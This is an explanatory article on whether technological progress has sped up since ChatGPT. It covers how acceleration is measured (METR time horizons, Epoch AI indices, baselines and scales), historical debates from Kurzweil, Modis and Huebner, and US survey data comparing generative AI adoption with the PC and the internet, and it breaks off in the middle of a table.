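# Has Technological Progress Sped Up Since Generative AI? Adoption, Measured Pace and Perceived Acceleration

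## What would it mean for technological progress to speed up?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, computer code and other material on request. It became a mass product in November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on the web. Since then, many people have said that technology is moving faster than it used to. They usually point to the rapid growth in users, the stream of new AI models (the trained programs underneath products like ChatGPT), and rising scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. User numbers, model releases and benchmark scores have all gone up, but that doesn't show whether any of them has gone up faster than before.

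### Four things that can speed up separately

Discussions of the pace of AI often conflate four things. Capability is what the best systems can do, and researchers use "the frontier" to mean the best result any model has reached by a given date. Release cadence is how often developers put out new models. Adoption is people or firms starting to use the technology, and diffusion is the spread of that use through a population. Economic effect is how that use changes output, prices, jobs or the supply of new ideas.

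Each of these can speed up while the others don't. If a developer stopped all research and gave away its current model, adoption would probably jump but capability would not improve. A laboratory that built a much better model and kept it in-house would advance what AI can do without changing anything an outsider could see.

More frequent releases can also make progress look faster when the underlying research has not sped up. Suppose a developer's internal model improves by one point a month and the developer publishes it once a year. The public version is then six months out of date on average. If the developer switches to a release every two months, the average lag falls to one month. The public gets a one-time gain of about five months of progress, although the research still advances at one point a month. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI allowed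 for a related problem by repeating its analysis on data interpolated in a straight line between successive record-setting models, so that frequent releases would not by themselves look like faster progress.

The gap between capability and economic effect can be especially large. The nonprofit tester METR, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, rates models by their time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. METR says an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could do everyone's job. The human times come from people new to the task, so an eight-hour task is one that would take a new hire or outside contractor eight hours. Someone who already knows the project might finish much sooner. The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have clear instructions and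 automatic scoring, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score.

In a November 2026 test, Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee. The six included Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists as the top two models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the group estimates from many benchmarks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that public benchmarks can't answer even the narrower question of whether AI speeds up AI development, and turns to evidence from inside the company.

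### Level, pace and acceleration

For each of the four, the level is how much there is at a given moment, such as the number of users or the length of a task. The pace is how much the level changes per unit of time, and acceleration is a rise in the pace. A car travelling at a steady 100 kilometres an hour covers a lot of ground, but it accelerates only when the driver speeds up to 120.

When a quantity grows by multiplication, fast growth is easily confused with accelerating growth. Suppose the time horizon of the best model begins at one hour and doubles every seven months. After t months it is 2^(t/7) hours, so it grows by a factor of 2^(12/7), or about 3.3, each year. This growth is very fast but steady, because the multiplier is the same every year. If the doubling time then drops to four months, the yearly multiplier rises to 2^(12/4), or 8, and progress has accelerated. The table shows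 two invented series, one of which switches to the shorter doubling time after year 2.

| Year | Steady series: level (hours) | Gain over the year | Yearly multiplier | Switching series: level (hours) | Yearly multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | – | – | 1.0 | – |
| 1 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 10.8 | 7.5 | 3.3 | 10.8 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 35.3 | 24.6 | 3.3 | 86.1 | 8 |
| 4 | 115.9 | 80.6 | 3.3 | 689.1 | 8 |

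The steady series grows at a constant rate of about 1.7 doublings a year, but its yearly gains alone make it look as if it is speeding up, because they rise from 2.3 hours in the first year to 80.6 in the fourth. Its five levels curve sharply upward on a linear scale and lie on a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiplications. The switching series curves upward on both scales.

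A quantity can also grow steadily on the ordinary scale while slowing down on the logarithmic one. If it goes 10, 20, 30, 40 in successive years, it rises by the same amount each year, but its yearly multiplier falls from 2 to 1.5 to 1.33. In a common statistical model of tests, the chance of a right answer follows an S-curve as ability rises, so models whose ability increases in equal steps might score 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. Someone watching only that benchmark would report a breakthrough in the middle and a plateau at the end, even though ability rose steadily.

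No scale is the true one. An employer who pays by the hour may well care about hours gained. But for judging whether the process behind the numbers has changed, it makes sense to pick the scale on which the past ran straight, because then a bend is news. METR found that an exponential curve, which is straight on a logarithmic scale, fitted the horizons of models from early 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. For time horizons, then, acceleration should mean that the doubling time has fallen. Epoch AI proceeds in this way: it takes the logarithm of the horizon first, and only then asks whether a bent curve predicts later models better than a straight one. (An exponential curve through data already on a logarithmic scale would mean something much wilder, namely double-exponential growth, where the growth rate itself grows exponentially.)

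### The choice of baseline

A claim of acceleration compares two periods, and the answer can depend on which periods are chosen. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts the doubling time at 196 days over the whole record since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. These are equivalent to roughly 3.6-fold, 6.9-fold and 17-fold growth a year on the same measure. Changing the measure also changes the figure. For models since 2023, METR's older, smaller set of tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days, compared with 131 on the new set.

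Estimates of a speedup are least reliable over short windows. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, scored well above the trend on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports how this changed the growth rate. If the trend breaks at the release of Claude Opus 4.5, growth rises 1.86-fold, from 15.5 points a year to 28.8. If it breaks one model later, at Opus 4.6, growth rises 4.28-fold, from 15.7 to 67.4. Both calculations use the same scores, but the later break leaves a window of about two months, in which a single high score largely determines the slope.

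Baselines also stack on top of each other. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% rise in the pace of the ECI frontier to April 2024. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found a newer speed-up, to roughly twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3, according to the summary by Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But that earlier period was the fast one in Epoch's data. If both estimates are right, the latest pace is close to four times the pace before 2024, and "twice as fast" and "four times as fast" describe the same present. (This is rough arithmetic, since one estimate covers the whole frontier and the other a single company.)

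Some claims do define acceleration. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) paraphrases it as requiring that Anthropic observe or expect overall capabilities to advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research, and that the automation of that research be a plausible cause. This specifies the baseline, the size of the change and the cause, but leaves the measure vague, because "overall capabilities" could refer to any of several indices that disagree.

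### Measured and perceived acceleration

Perceived acceleration is people's judgement or feeling that progress has sped up, whatever the measurements show. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* separates this perception from the measurements. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Mythos Preview two months after that. "It feels like an acceleration," Todd wrote, before examining benchmark results, revenue, the productivity of AI researchers and the price of computing power. He found signs of a speed-up in some of them but concluded that it was too early to tell.

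Progress can feel as if it is speeding up even when its pace has not changed. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, gave the example of the internet, which grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes in two years during the 1980s without the general public noticing. A decade later it grew from 20 million to 80 million nodes, again in two years, and the effect was conspicuous. The growth was fourfold both times, but people encounter the absolute increase in daily life, and that rose from 60,000 nodes to 60 million. Kurzweil also thought that people get used to the pace they have recently lived through and expect it to continue, so the same person can be startled by recent progress and still underestimate what comes next.

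### The dispute before 2022

People felt that technology was speeding up long before chatbots. In 1910 the architect Daniel Burnham told a town planning conference in London that the pace of development had accelerated immensely. The best-known statement of the idea is in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a 1958 memoir of the mathematician by his friend Stanislaw Ulam. Ulam recalled a conversation about "the ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human life could not go on as people knew it. Kurzweil and others have quoted these words as von Neumann's own, but they are Ulam's paraphrase, and they contain no measurable quantity that could be used to check the claim.

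Kurzweil plotted the speed per constant dollar of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, and the line curved upward even on a logarithmic scale. By his figures, the doubling time was three years between 1910 and 1950, two years from then until 1966, and one year by 2001. This is acceleration in the strict sense, with a measure, a scale and a baseline. He attributed it to feedback, because each generation of tools helps to build the next, and people put more resources into improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective.

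He then went much further, claiming that the overall rate of technical progress was doubling every decade, so that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2001. He measured this progress in "paradigm shifts", or fundamental changes in approach, but there is no agreed way to count them.

The forecaster Theodore Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, tried to count them anyway and came to the opposite conclusion. He assumed that the great turning points of history are about equally important, and defined the importance of each as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. The added complexity is then ΔC = I/ΔT, where I is the common importance and ΔT is the gap to the next turning point, so halving the gap doubles the added complexity by definition. He merged thirteen lists of milestones, with 302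 dates from the Big Bang onward, into 28 standard milestones and fitted two curves to the results. One was exponential, and the other was the bell-shaped growth rate of a logistic (S-shaped) curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off. The logistic version fitted better, at a confidence level of 70% against 30%, and put the fastest change in history at around 1990.

The exponential curve predicted new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, while the logistic curve predicted the next one around 2033. About twenty years later, Modis reported in an update of *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that none of the three milestones predicted by the exponential curve had appeared.

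That is less decisive than it sounds, since Modis also judged what counts as a milestone. He included his own list among the original thirteen partly because the other authors had neglected the twentieth century, where the supposed peak lies. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* also notes that the same milestones could form the first half of a logistic curve or a run-up to a singularity. METR similarly warns that a logistic curve fitted to time horizons can put the ceiling almost anywhere if the data cover only the curve's left side, which looks like an exponential.

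In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) uses a shorter list of fourteen milestones, from the taming of fire to AI, which he dates to 2023. He places AI near the top of the bell curve and expects a weaker cluster of inventions around 2050. His formula can't test this yet because a milestone's complexity depends on the time until the next one, and the milestone after AI hasn't arrived.

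In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, the physicist Jonathan Huebner (2005) also found a slowdown, using a different method. He took 7,198 events since the Dark Ages from a published history of science and technology and divided the number per year by the world's population. A curve fitted to the results peaked in 1873 and fell throughout the twentieth century. American patents per person peaked in 1916, with an upswing in the 1990s. Huebner suspected that the cause was an economic limit to technology, or perhaps a limit of the human brain.

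Huebner's nineteenth-century peak depends heavily on dividing innovations by population. He granted that the twentieth century produced more innovations in total than the nineteenth, but population grew by a larger proportion. It rose almost 3.8-fold between 1900 and 2000, so innovations per person could fall by half while the yearly total nearly doubled. The per-person figure measures how inventive the average person is. Someone who asks whether the world is changing faster probably wants the total, and Huebner's own source gives no sign that the total peaked in the nineteenth century. He did allow that certain inventions, including artificial intelligence, might raise the rate again.

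## How many people use generative AI, and did it spread faster than the PC and the internet?

More than 60% of working-age Americans use generative AI, and about a quarter of American businesses say they do. It reached that many people faster than the personal computer (PC) or the internet did, although its early lead over the PC at work was small and depends partly on which launch dates are compared. Since 2024, the share of working-age Americans who use it has grown at a steady rate of about ten percentage points a year.

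Estimates of AI adoption in the United States vary widely because researchers asked different people different questions. For late 2025 alone, the estimates include 18%, 41%, 54% and 78%.

### Weekly users of ChatGPT

The biggest numbers come from companies. On 3 December 2026 DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* relayed a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying. Companies generally define a weekly user as an account active at least once in a week, so someone who asked a single question counts as much as someone who used ChatGPT all week. OpenAI also can't reliably tell who is behind each account. Someone with separate work and home accounts may count twice, while a family that shares a login counts once.

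The figure also covers only one product, so it leaves out people who use only Google's Gemini or the AI built into Microsoft's office software. Adding up all the companies' figures would count many people more than once, because many use several products. OpenAI's own numbers also differ in coverage. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) covers only individual plans, free and paid, and leaves out business accounts. That omission is probably small, since about 9 million of the company's 900 million weekly users in February 2026 were paying business users.

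### The Real-Time Population Survey

A survey of individuals avoids the double counting. The Real-Time Population Survey is an online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64, modelled on the Current Population Survey, which the US government uses to track employment. For *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) added questions about generative AI to it. They tested these on 2,551 people in June 2024, then put the full set to 5,014 people in August and 5,329 in November. The respondents came from a commercial panel of about 15 million people, which isn't a random sample of the country, so the researchers weighted the answers to match the government survey on education, employment, occupation and other traits.

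Respondents first read a definition of generative AI, with ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney (an image generator) as examples. A quarter of them had never heard of it and skipped the remaining questions about it. They count as non-users, though some may have used it without knowing, inside a search engine or a word processor. The others said whether they used it for their job and whether they used it outside their job.

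In the combined August and November results, 39.6% used generative AI for work or outside work. That definition of a user is generous, since it includes the 7.3% who hadn't used it in the previous week. Only 9.2% had used it every day. Among people with jobs, 26.5% used it for work, 22.9% had done so in the previous week, and 9.0% every workday.

Online panels may attract people who are comfortable with technology, which would inflate the results. Bick and colleagues checked for this by comparing their results with a Pew Research Center survey that drew its sample from postal addresses and included people without internet access. Pew found in February 2024 that 27% of adults under 65 had ever used ChatGPT. In the Real-Time Population Survey half a year later, the figure was 29%. Because use rose in between, a large bias is unlikely. The same questions in a second online survey, in December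 2024, gave an overall rate of use of 40.7%.

The economists also estimated lower and upper bounds on how much people used the technology. For example, someone who worked 40 hours over five days might report using AI on several of those days but not all, for between 15 minutes and an hour each day. That person used AI for at least two days of 15 minutes, or 1.3% of the week's hours, and at most four days of an hour, or 10%. Across all workers, including the large majority who hadn't used AI that week, the estimate was between 1.3% and 5.4% of American work hours.

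Users then estimated how many extra hours the same work would have taken without AI. The average was 5.4% of their working time, or about 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. Averaged over all workers, including those who don't use AI, the saving was 1.4% of hours. These figures are based on users' guesses, and saved time raises output only if people use it to do more work.

The 39% figure is still widely quoted, but in October 2025 Bick and colleagues raised their estimate of adoption in late 2024 to 45%. The newest estimate, for the second quarter of 2026, is 61.8%. That is 22 points above the old figure, but about six of those points come from the revision.

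Ever having used generative AI is an even looser standard for adoption. Wagener (2025), in *2025 Survey of Product Impact in the Connected Economy*, a report for a technology industry association, found that about three in five American adults had used it at least once, but only 17% used it daily, up from 12% eight months earlier. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), from the St. Louis Fed, one of the US central bank's regional banks, uses the Real-Time Population Survey and describes adoption at work as widespread but shallow. More than 80% of occupations have at least a fifth of their workers using AI, but only 40% have at least half.

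### What businesses report

The official figures on American firms come from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which goes to 200,000 businesses every two weeks, of which about 20,000 respond. In the two weeks to 1 November 2026, 25.0% of businesses with employees said they had used AI, according to bureau data in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Use varies a lot by industry. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports 39.7% for the information sector in May 2026 and around 14% for retail.

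The bureau has changed its question twice. From September 2023 it asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% said yes at the start and about 10% by late 2025. The first change came in November 2025, when the bureau began asking about use in any business function, and the figure jumped to 17%. It rose because firms could now count marketing, accounting and office work, not because their use of AI had nearly doubled in a few weeks.

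The second change was to the question's wording. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, found that because of an executive order, the bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI" since 19 October 2026, with a note that this used to be called AI. The share answering yes fell from 24.6% to 24.2% and then rose to 25.0%, which is within the survey's usual variation. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that more firms now say they don't know whether they use it.

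Even the broader question may undercount the firms that use AI. The European Union's statistical office shows firms a list of eight AI technologies and asks whether they use any of them for any purpose. In Europe, five times as many firms use AI for some purpose as use it for production. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) applies that ratio to American data from early 2025 and estimates that 34% of firms used AI, twice the share the bureau measured after broadening its question. Bick, Blandin and Deming, three of the paper's five authors, had earlier suspected that workers were using AI informally, ahead of their employers. They now think the narrow question caused most of the gap between workers and firms.

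Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, set out to explain why estimates of US AI adoption range from 18% to 78%. The Census Bureau found that 18% of firms used AI in December 2025. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. The Atlanta Fed's survey of executives found that 54% of the workforce was employed at firms that use large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, and 78% at firms that use AI of any kind. These last two figures count all of a firm's employees, even if only a few of them use AI.

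Allen thinks that differences in sampling and in the unit counted are the main reason for the spread. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of American firms but employ only 27% of workers, while firms with 250 or more are under 1% of firms and employ 56%. Since big firms adopt AI more often, weighting firms by their workforce pushes the rate up. But the Census Bureau has done that weighting with its own data, and it doesn't go very far. Bonney and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that it raises the 18% to 32%. That closes less than a quarter of the distance to 78%. The rest must have other causes, perhaps a looser idea of what counts as use, or executives who feel some pressure to say yes. (Allen mentions both.)

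Executives' habits suggest that those who report using AI may use it very little. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Of the firms, 69% used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of an hour and a half a week.

Spending records provide a check that doesn't rely on memory. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product by September 2026, about double the Census Bureau's rate for the same month. The data come from Ramp, a corporate card and bill payment company whose customers probably adopt new software sooner than the average business. Payment data also exclude firms whose staff use only free versions.

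### The comparison with the PC and the internet

Bick and colleagues copied the wording of questions that the US government had asked about computers since October 1984, so that the answers would be comparable. They then lined up the technologies by years since the first mass-market product. For the PC they chose the IBM PC of August 1981, and for the internet April 1995, when the National Science Foundation shut down its own network and commercial traffic took over. Generative AI starts with ChatGPT in November 2022. (They chose the dates partly by asking ChatGPT, and they print its answers in an appendix.)

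On this timeline, generative AI was at 39% after two years. The internet was at 20% after two years and 60% after seven, and the PC was at 20% after three. Generative AI's lead over the PC came almost entirely from use outside work, where it had reached 34% and the PC 5%. Home computers were expensive in 1984, whereas ChatGPT has a free version that runs on devices people already own.

At work the two were much closer, with 27% for generative AI after two years and 25% for the PC after three. No survey asked Americans about computers in 1983, so there is no PC figure for the two-year mark, and the authors had to judge whether the two paths looked alike. Their conclusion has gone back and forth. The first version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) reported that generative AI had spread faster than the PC and the internet, without separating work from home. The revision of February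 2025 found that adoption at work had been only as fast as the PC's, and the revision of October 2025 kept that wording. The published version of October 2026 reports that adoption at work was faster than the PC's. The abstracts of the last two versions give identical survey figures for late 2024, so those figures alone can't explain the change.

In the first quarter of 2026, a little over three years after ChatGPT's release, 43% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs. In October 1984, the same length of time after the IBM PC's release, 25% used a computer for theirs.

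The launch dates are still debatable. Three popular computers, including the Apple II, went on sale in 1977, and Bick and colleagues note that starting there would make the PC's spread look slower. Generative AI could also be dated from June 2020, when OpenAI began to offer outside developers access to its earlier model GPT-3. The table shows how each choice changes the average yearly gain in use at work.

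| Starting point | Survey date | Years elapsed | Workers using it | Average gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM PC, August 1981 | October 1984 | 3.2 | 25% | 8 points |
| Apple II and rivals, 1977 | October 1984 | about 7 | 25% | 3 to 4 points |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Early 2026 | 3.2 | 43% | 13 points |
| GPT-3, June 2020 | Early 2026 | 5.7 | 43% | 8 points |

If generative AI's start is dated to 2020, it has spread at work at about the pace of the PC. But that comparison seems to understate AI's speed, since few people outside software companies could use GPT-3 in 2020, while anyone with the money could buy an IBM PC in 1981. If each count starts with the first version ordinary people could get, the PC's date should arguably move back to 1977 and ChatGPT's should stay roughly where it is, which widens AI's lead over the PC.

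An earlier start date also makes the internet's spread look slower. Counted from 1991, when the World Wide Web opened to the public, the internet reached 20% adoption in about year six instead of year two.

### "Time to 100 million users"

Most people know this comparison from charts of how long products took to reach a round number of users. The best-known version comes from analysts at the bank UBS, who estimated in early 2023 that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users two months after its launch, compared with nine months for TikTok and two and a half years for Instagram. They used web traffic estimates because OpenAI had not published a monthly user count.

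Newer charts use larger user counts. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* counts from each product's launch and reports that Facebook took eight and a half years to reach a billion monthly users. In one respect this comparison understates ChatGPT's lead, because monthly counts include people who don't use a product every week. But fewer than a billion people were online when Facebook launched in 2004, so it could not have had a billion users at first, whereas more than five billion were online when ChatGPT launched. Absolute user counts therefore reflect both a product's appeal and the number of people who could use it at launch. Bick and colleagues avoid this problem by using shares of a fixed population.

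The web page *Adopted faster than any technology in history* compares unlike measures. It sets the five days ChatGPT took to reach a million users against the 1,277 days Netflix took to reach a million paying subscribers. It also compares the 22 years the PC took to reach 70% with the 33 months generative AI took to reach 54%, a lower threshold. The page describes the 70% as a share of households, but in the survey by Bick and colleagues it is the share of individuals who used a computer.

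Its figure of 17 years for the PC to reach 40% doesn't fit that survey well either. PC use rose steadily from 20% in year three to 70% in year 22, and a straight line between those points crosses 40% in about year 11. By that estimate, generative AI still reached 40% faster than the PC, but by nine years instead of fifteen.

### Has the growth of use sped up?

Bick and colleagues now publish their results every quarter in the data series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* and *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*. All the figures below use the revised estimates.

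| Quarter | Any use, adults 18–64 | Use for work, employed adults | Share of work hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 44.6% | 33.3% | – |
| Q4 2024 | 46.3% | 31.0% | 1.4% |
| Q1 2025 | 48.0% | 32.7% | 1.6% |
| Q2 2025 | 51.9% | 35.1% | 1.8% |
| Q3 2025 | 54.5% | 37.4% | 1.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 55.9% | 40.7% | 2.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 57.9% | 43.4% | 2.2% |
| Q2 2026 | 61.8% | 45.2% | 2.2% |

Overall use grew steadily. It rose by 9.9 points in the year to the third quarter of 2025, and the yearly gains for the next three quarters were 9.6, 9.9 and 9.9 points.

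Whether growth slowed depends a little on the scale used. Proportional growth slowed from 22% a year to 19%, but a share can't keep growing by a fixed percentage because it can't go above 100%. New technologies usually spread along an S-curve, which becomes a straight line when plotted as the logarithm of users divided by non-users. On that scale, the first yearly gain was 0.40 and the last was 0.41.

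The trend in use for work is less clear. Use fell in late 2024, then rose, with the largest quarterly gain (3.4 points) at the end of 2025 and smaller gains since. If each survey wave still includes about 3,500 employed people, as in 2024, sampling error alone could shift the difference between two quarters by more than two points either way. Growth clearly sped up during 2025 if measured from the third quarter of 2024, but only slightly if measured from the dip one quarter later.

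People are also using generative AI more intensively. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, the share of workers who had used it in the past week rose from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2% in the second quarter of 2026. The share of work hours in which they used it rose from 4.1% to 6.3% over roughly the same period. Hours rose proportionally faster than users, so the average weekly user now spends about a tenth more time with it.

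The evidence of acceleration is better for businesses. Under the "any business function" wording, the Census Bureau's figure for AI use rose from 17.3% to 19.8% in the 22 weeks to 19 April 2026, and then to 24.6% in the next 24 weeks. The average weekly gain rose from 0.11 to 0.20 percentage points, and proportional growth was also faster. But the record is short, and this survey's results have been misleading before. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of the bureau's data that seemed to show AI use falling at large companies. When Willison redrew the chart a year later, it showed about 40% of companies with 250 or more employees using AI, up from around 30% in February 2026.

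ChatGPT's growth has been much less regular. It had over 300 million weekly users in December 2024 and 900 million in February 2026, growth of about 8% a month. From February to early September the total grew by less than 2% a month, although OpenAI had written at the end of June that adoption "accelerated across regions". In late July it was still just short of a billion, seven months behind OpenAI's original plan, according to *ChatGPT штурмует отметку в 1 млрд пользователей в неделю* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a Russian news item based on reporting by The Information.

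ChatGPT's growth sped up again in the autumn. ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026) relays an interview in which Adam Fry, who leads OpenAI's consumer product, said ChatGPT had 1.2 billion users in early November, up 200 million in two months. That is nearly 10% a month, far above the summer's rate but only a little above 2025's. At that pace, ChatGPT would have reached about 1.3 billion users by early December, when OpenAI said only that it had passed 1.2 billion.

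## Does fast adoption show that technology itself is advancing faster?

Fast adoption is weak evidence that technology is improving faster. A free program that runs on phones people already own would spread quickly whether or not research had sped up. But adoption can cause later progress, because users bring in money and data.

Daren Tang heads the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents and copyright. Tang (2026), in the *Foreword* to a WIPO report on how technologies spread, wrote that people sense the world is "spinning faster". He compared the telegraph, which took decades to spread worldwide, with ChatGPT, which by his account reached 100 million users in a month. (UBS estimated two.) Tang was writing about how fast technologies spread. Anyone who takes such comparisons as a sign that technology itself is advancing faster needs a longer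 argument:

1. Generative AI has spread unusually fast.
2. Technologies spread faster when they improve faster.
3. Therefore, technology is improving faster than it used to.

### Has generative AI spread unusually fast?

The survey by Bick and colleagues supports the first premise, since generative AI reached 40% of working-age Americans sooner than the PC or the internet did. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject it. "Deployment is not diffusion," they wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). A company can put a new feature in front of hundreds of millions of people overnight, but they ask how many people use it, for how long and for what.

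They especially criticize the chart of "time to 100 million users". It compares ChatGPT with Instagram, Facebook and Twitter, which are of little use until other people join. It also includes Spotify, which at first required an invitation, and Netflix, which charged a subscription for a limited catalogue. They also argue that two months is only long enough to count the people who will try any app with enough buzz. They note that ChatGPT apparently needed another year to grow from 100 million users to 200 million. That objection looks weaker now that ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion users.

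Economists usually measure the speed of adoption by fitting an S-curve to the share of people who use a technology:

share at time t = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

Here K is the ceiling that use reaches, b is the speed of the climb, and a sets the date when it begins. Use climbs from 12% to 88% of the ceiling in four years if b is 1, and in eight years if b is 0.5. Griliches (1957) used this curve in *Hybrid Corn* to compare how quickly American states took up hybrid seed corn, a high-yielding crossbred seed that reached the market in quantity in the early 1930s.

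For generative AI in the United States, b has been about 0.4 since 2024, assuming that everyone eventually uses it. At that rate, the climb from 12% to 88% would take almost ten years. If use levels off at 80% instead, b is nearer 0.6 and the equivalent climb takes about seven years. Growth must have been much steeper in the first two years, because if b had been 0.4 from the start, 29% of working-age Americans would already have been using generative AI on the day ChatGPT came out.

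So the first premise is true of the early spread and doubtful after that. The second premise also fits poorly with the timing. Epoch AI estimates that capabilities began to improve almost twice as fast in April 2024, but adoption, measured on this scale, had slowed by late that year.

### What sets the speed of adoption?

Better products tend to spread faster, but people compare a new product with what they already use, so they respond to the size of its advantage, not to how fast that advantage is growing. A technology could improve greatly once, stop improving, and keep spreading for decades.

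Hybrid corn is a good test because the technical gain was about the same everywhere. Griliches (1960) reported in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* that hybrids yielded roughly 15 to 20% more than ordinary corn in all regions, yet farmers in Iowa switched much faster than farmers in Alabama. He traced most of the difference to profit. A 15% gain adds 7.5 bushels an acre on land that yields 50 bushels, but only 3 on land that yields 20. Farms with more acres of corn also gained more in total.

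Profit also affected the level at which adoption stopped rising. By 1959 nearly all the corn in most of the Corn Belt was hybrid, while the share had levelled off at 30 to 60% in the dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota. Starting dates varied because breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each locality. They produced few good ones for the South until the mid-1940s, which is why farmers there looked slow to adopt.

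Adoption can also accelerate when the product doesn't change. The sociologist Everett Rogers described how people with technical expertise or a taste for risk adopt first, the mainstream follows once the technology is proven, and the cautious come last. In what economists call epidemic models, people learn about a product from those who already use it. New adoptions then speed up as the number of users grows and slow down as fewer non-users remain, so total adoption follows an S-curve.

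The second premise also fails for some larger comparisons. Electricity spread faster and more evenly across American industries than information technology later did. But computers have improved much faster than electricity did, as Jovanovic and Rousseau (2001) note in *Moore's Law and Learning-By-Doing*.

ChatGPT's free version helped it spread, but it also helped that people can use it by typing ordinary sentences and that it needed no new network. WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026) says ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days because of a "ready-made global digital infrastructure". Electric cars, by contrast, need charging stations, and solar panels took more than half a century to gain a significant share of the market. Rules also affect how fast a technology spreads. Genetically modified cotton took about ten years to cover 80% of the cotton land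 in the United States but only five in South Africa, which WIPO attributes partly to simpler approval.

A new product can also spread quickly by drawing on an existing product's users. Threads, a social network for short posts that Meta launched in 2023, at first grew at least as fast as ChatGPT, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. Almost nothing about it was technically new. It worked much like Twitter, which was then seventeen years old, but people could join with their Instagram accounts.

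The first ChatGPT was a smaller technical step than its reception suggested. OpenAI built it from a model that had finished training in early 2022, months before the release, and outside developers could already pay to use similar models. ChatGPT added a chat window, further training in conversation, and free access for the public.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, are the opposite case. They were one of the largest technical advances of the period, yet almost a year after OpenAI added them to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose them on a given day, by Narayanan and Kapoor's figures. Use rose sharply in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 with a switch that selected a reasoning model automatically. Someone tracking adoption would have dated the advance about a year late, and the rise they saw would have mainly reflected a change in how ChatGPT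 selected models.

### Were technologies already arriving faster before 2022?

Technologies have been reaching new countries faster for two centuries. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2008) estimated the adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its adoption in a country, for 15 technologies in 166 countries. They had no direct record of most adoption dates, so they inferred them from how use of the technology grew in each country. Use usually grows steeply just after a technology arrives and then flattens, so a country where it is still growing steeply probably adopted the technology recently. For steam and motor ships, patented in the United States in 1788, this method gives adoption dates of 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria.

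The average lag was 47 years, or 45 in the version published in 2010. A technology invented ten years later than another had a lag 4.3 years shorter on average. Lags shortened at almost the same rate before and after 1950, so the trend started long before the digital revolution. Comin and Hobijn also pointed out that the trend can't continue forever, because a lag that keeps shrinking by a fixed number of years eventually reaches zero.

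*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended the method to 31 technologies and 139 countries. The table gives some of the paper's average lags.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag (years) |
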